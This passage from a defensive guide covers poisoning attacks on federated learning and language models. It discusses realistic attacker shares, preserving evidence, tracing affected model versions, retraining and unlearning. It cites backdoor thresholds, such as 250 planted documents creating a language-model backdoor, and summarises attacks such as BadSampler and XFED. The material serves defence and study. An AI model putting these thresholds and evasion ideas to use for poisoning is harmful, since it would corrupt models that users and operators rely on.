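A real audit would also need to change two of the study's choices. The study's test set combined records held back by the ten hospitals, which did no harm in the simulation, but a real insider could mislabel test records as well as training records. The study also compared individual hospitals only when there was no attack. In one division of the data, joint training raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 for three hospitals with death rates below 1%, while two with rates near 10% gained almost nothing. A robust rule could take that benefit away from the hospitals that need it most, so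 an auditor should measure each hospital's results during an attack.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider such large shares of malicious clients unrealistic. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, they noted that published work on untargeted attacks usually gave the attacker 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would need to control 250 million phones. The researchers put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who alters only the data on devices, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters their updates.

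At those shares, data poisoning reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by 0.1 to 2 percentage points on three datasets, and model poisoning reduced it by 3.7 to 10 points. The researchers called this highly robust, although many services would consider it serious if one client in 10,000 could reduce accuracy by nine or ten points. With robust rules, even a 1% share usually reduced accuracy by less than one point.

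These estimates assume that the service already keeps Sybils out. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its account checks instead of deploying federated learning. A service with open registration therefore cannot use their figures to estimate how many Sybils to expect. Mozaffari and colleagues, who share an author with that study, expect attackers to control less than 1% of the clients of a well-protected app, but more than 10% where fake clients can join.

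Later work disagrees about the right range. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within all of the 2021 study's practical limits. *XFED* (2026) argues that malware on genuine devices is a more realistic way to gain a large share than fake clients, and describes an attack in which the infected devices never communicate with each other. If such an attack works as described, an identity gate would admit the devices, and a search for coordination might find none.

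Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, propose testing with 1% to 10% malicious clients, selected at random in the same way as other clients. If a server picks ten of 100 clients in each round, an attacker who controls ten would have four or more picked in fewer than 1% of rounds. The attacker would need to control about 70 to have at least four picked in almost every round. With so few malicious clients, chosen at random, several attacks that had looked strong became unstable or visibly damaged the model's performance on its normal task. Because results can vary from round to round, Chen and colleagues average them over the last 10% of training. Their paper is a preprint that still contains drafting notes, so the details may change.

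Including the identity check in the test resolves much of the dispute. If a service verifies devices well, its auditor should concentrate on a small number of hijacked ones. If anyone can register, the auditor should assume that Sybils can become the majority. Even with good checks, hijacked devices that make up a small share overall can be a majority within one language or region. The auditor should also confirm that the defence is in use, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list include a robust aggregation rule.

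### Stop collection and keep the evidence

When a test or a complaint shows that a model has learned planted data, the operator should close the channel the data came through and stop any automatic retraining. Blocking only the known Sybils is not enough, because the attacker may control others. If the current model could hurt users, the operator should replace it with an earlier version while the investigation continues.

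Deleting the planted data immediately would destroy evidence. Investigators need the original data, the account and collection records, the filter settings and every saved version of the model. They should store hashes of these files separately, so that an insider cannot alter the evidence unnoticed.

In federated learning, the evidence includes the clients' updates, and a server that discards them loses one way of repairing the model. FedRecover, a method that Khan and colleagues describe, needs every client's update and the shared model from every round. Storing the updates at four bytes per number would take about 400 terabytes for a model with 100 million parameters, 1,000 clients per round and 1,000 rounds. The updates can also reveal information about private training data, and some services encrypt them so that the server can't see them individually. The operator has to decide before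 an attack which records to keep.

### Find every affected version

The last clean version dates from before the first planted item entered training, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. In the hospital test, noisy Sybils joined in round 10 and controlled the FoolsGold result by round 26. If the server had removed them then and continued from the current model, it would have kept the effects of their earlier updates, because the last clean model was from round 9.

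Investigators then have to trace the poison forwards by listing every model trained on the affected dataset, every model fine-tuned from one of those, and every dataset containing text that any of them generated. They can look these up if the records of each document's origin also show which training runs used it. Without those records, they have to search for similar text or use the attribution methods described earlier, and may miss part of the poison.

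The hospital ledger offers a similar benefit, because it records which hospital submitted an accepted update in each round. But revoking a credential blocks later submissions without removing updates already merged into the model. The ledger also holds only hashes of the updates, so anyone who wants to recalculate a round without the attacker must have kept the updates elsewhere.

### Retrain from a clean snapshot

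Retraining without the planted data is the most dependable repair if investigators have found nearly all of it. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can put the backdoor into the new model too. In tests on image models, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that retraining without the identified poison worked poorly when investigators had identified 80% or less of it, even if only 1% of the training data had been poisoned.

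A thorough clean-up can still fail if the absolute number of planted documents left is high enough to create a backdoor. Suppose an attacker planted 1,300 documents and investigators found 80% of them. The remaining 260 would exceed the 250 that created a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Finding 95% would leave 65, fewer than the 100 that failed to create one in those experiments. If the documents came from 26 sites with 50 pages each, origin records would let investigators remove all 1,300 after confirming that one page from each site was planted.

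Full retraining can take a lot of computation, but good system design can reduce it. If the developer assigned whole sources to partitions, as described earlier, they need to retrain only one submodel to remove a hostile source. Starting from a clean snapshot also saves work, though the developer must still remove the poison from the data used after that point.

FedRecover reduces the work for federated clients. After the server has identified and excluded the malicious clients, it replays the training and estimates what each honest client would have sent:

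estimated update = old update + H · (recovered model − old model)

where H is an estimate of how quickly the client's update changes as the model changes. The server regularly asks for real updates to correct its errors. In the settings that Khan and colleagues used for handwritten digits, it asked for them in the first 20 rounds and every tenth round after that, or about 218 of 2,000 rounds, plus some final tuning.

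FedRecover saves less on harder data. For small colour photographs, it used real updates in about 28 of 100 rounds, and Chen and colleagues report that it performs worse on such data than on digits. It also does not suit services that choose different phones in each round, because most phones then have no continuous history.

### Remove the influence without retraining

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy requests, where the developer knows exactly which records to remove. After a poisoning attack, the developer usually has only an incomplete list of the poisoned records.

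One method, SSD, weakens the parameters that are unusually important to the unwanted examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports poor results when investigators had found only part of the poison. SSD was an exception, but in another of the study's tests it did no better than leaving the model alone. Schoepf and Foster adapted SSD to work with incomplete lists of poisoned examples and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

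Repairs vary in success even when investigators have found all the poison. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reported that a small image model recovered well after an attacker flipped up to half the labels. *MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success depended heavily on the type of attack. PGU, a method of the same kind as the 2023 one, failed to preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled pictures to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

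An attacker can also interfere with the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) described planted data that makes later removal slow and compute-intensive. The finding applies to unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data, so a developer who uses one should still set aside time and compute for full retraining.

Further training on clean data is simpler, but it often leaves some of the effect. In the language-model experiments described earlier, it weakened one backdoor only slowly and failed to remove another. Forethought suggests adding ten known triggers and then training them out, in the hope that the attacker's unknown trigger disappears too. This idea needs to be tested before developers can rely on it.

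Unlearning or extra training can be a reasonable temporary measure while a new model trains. If a model's errors could seriously hurt people, the developer should plan to replace it.

### Test the repaired system

Before releasing the repaired model, the operator should run the original test plan on both the repaired and poisoned versions. If the poisoned version passes, the tests cannot detect the problem, and a pass by the repaired model is little evidence that the repair worked.

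The tests should include the exact trigger or question that exposed the attack and variations on it, and should measure how well the new model performs on data from each group of honest sources. If the clean-up removed all the data from several sites in a small language, for example, the new model may have lost the backdoor but become much worse in that language. The operator can then look for honest sources to replace the lost data before release.

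Before resuming collection, the operator should close the opening that let the attacker in and test the new check by trying to get past it with fresh identities. New contributions can first go into a separate dataset that doesn't affect the live model. The operator can compare that dataset with the reference sample for a while before training on it.
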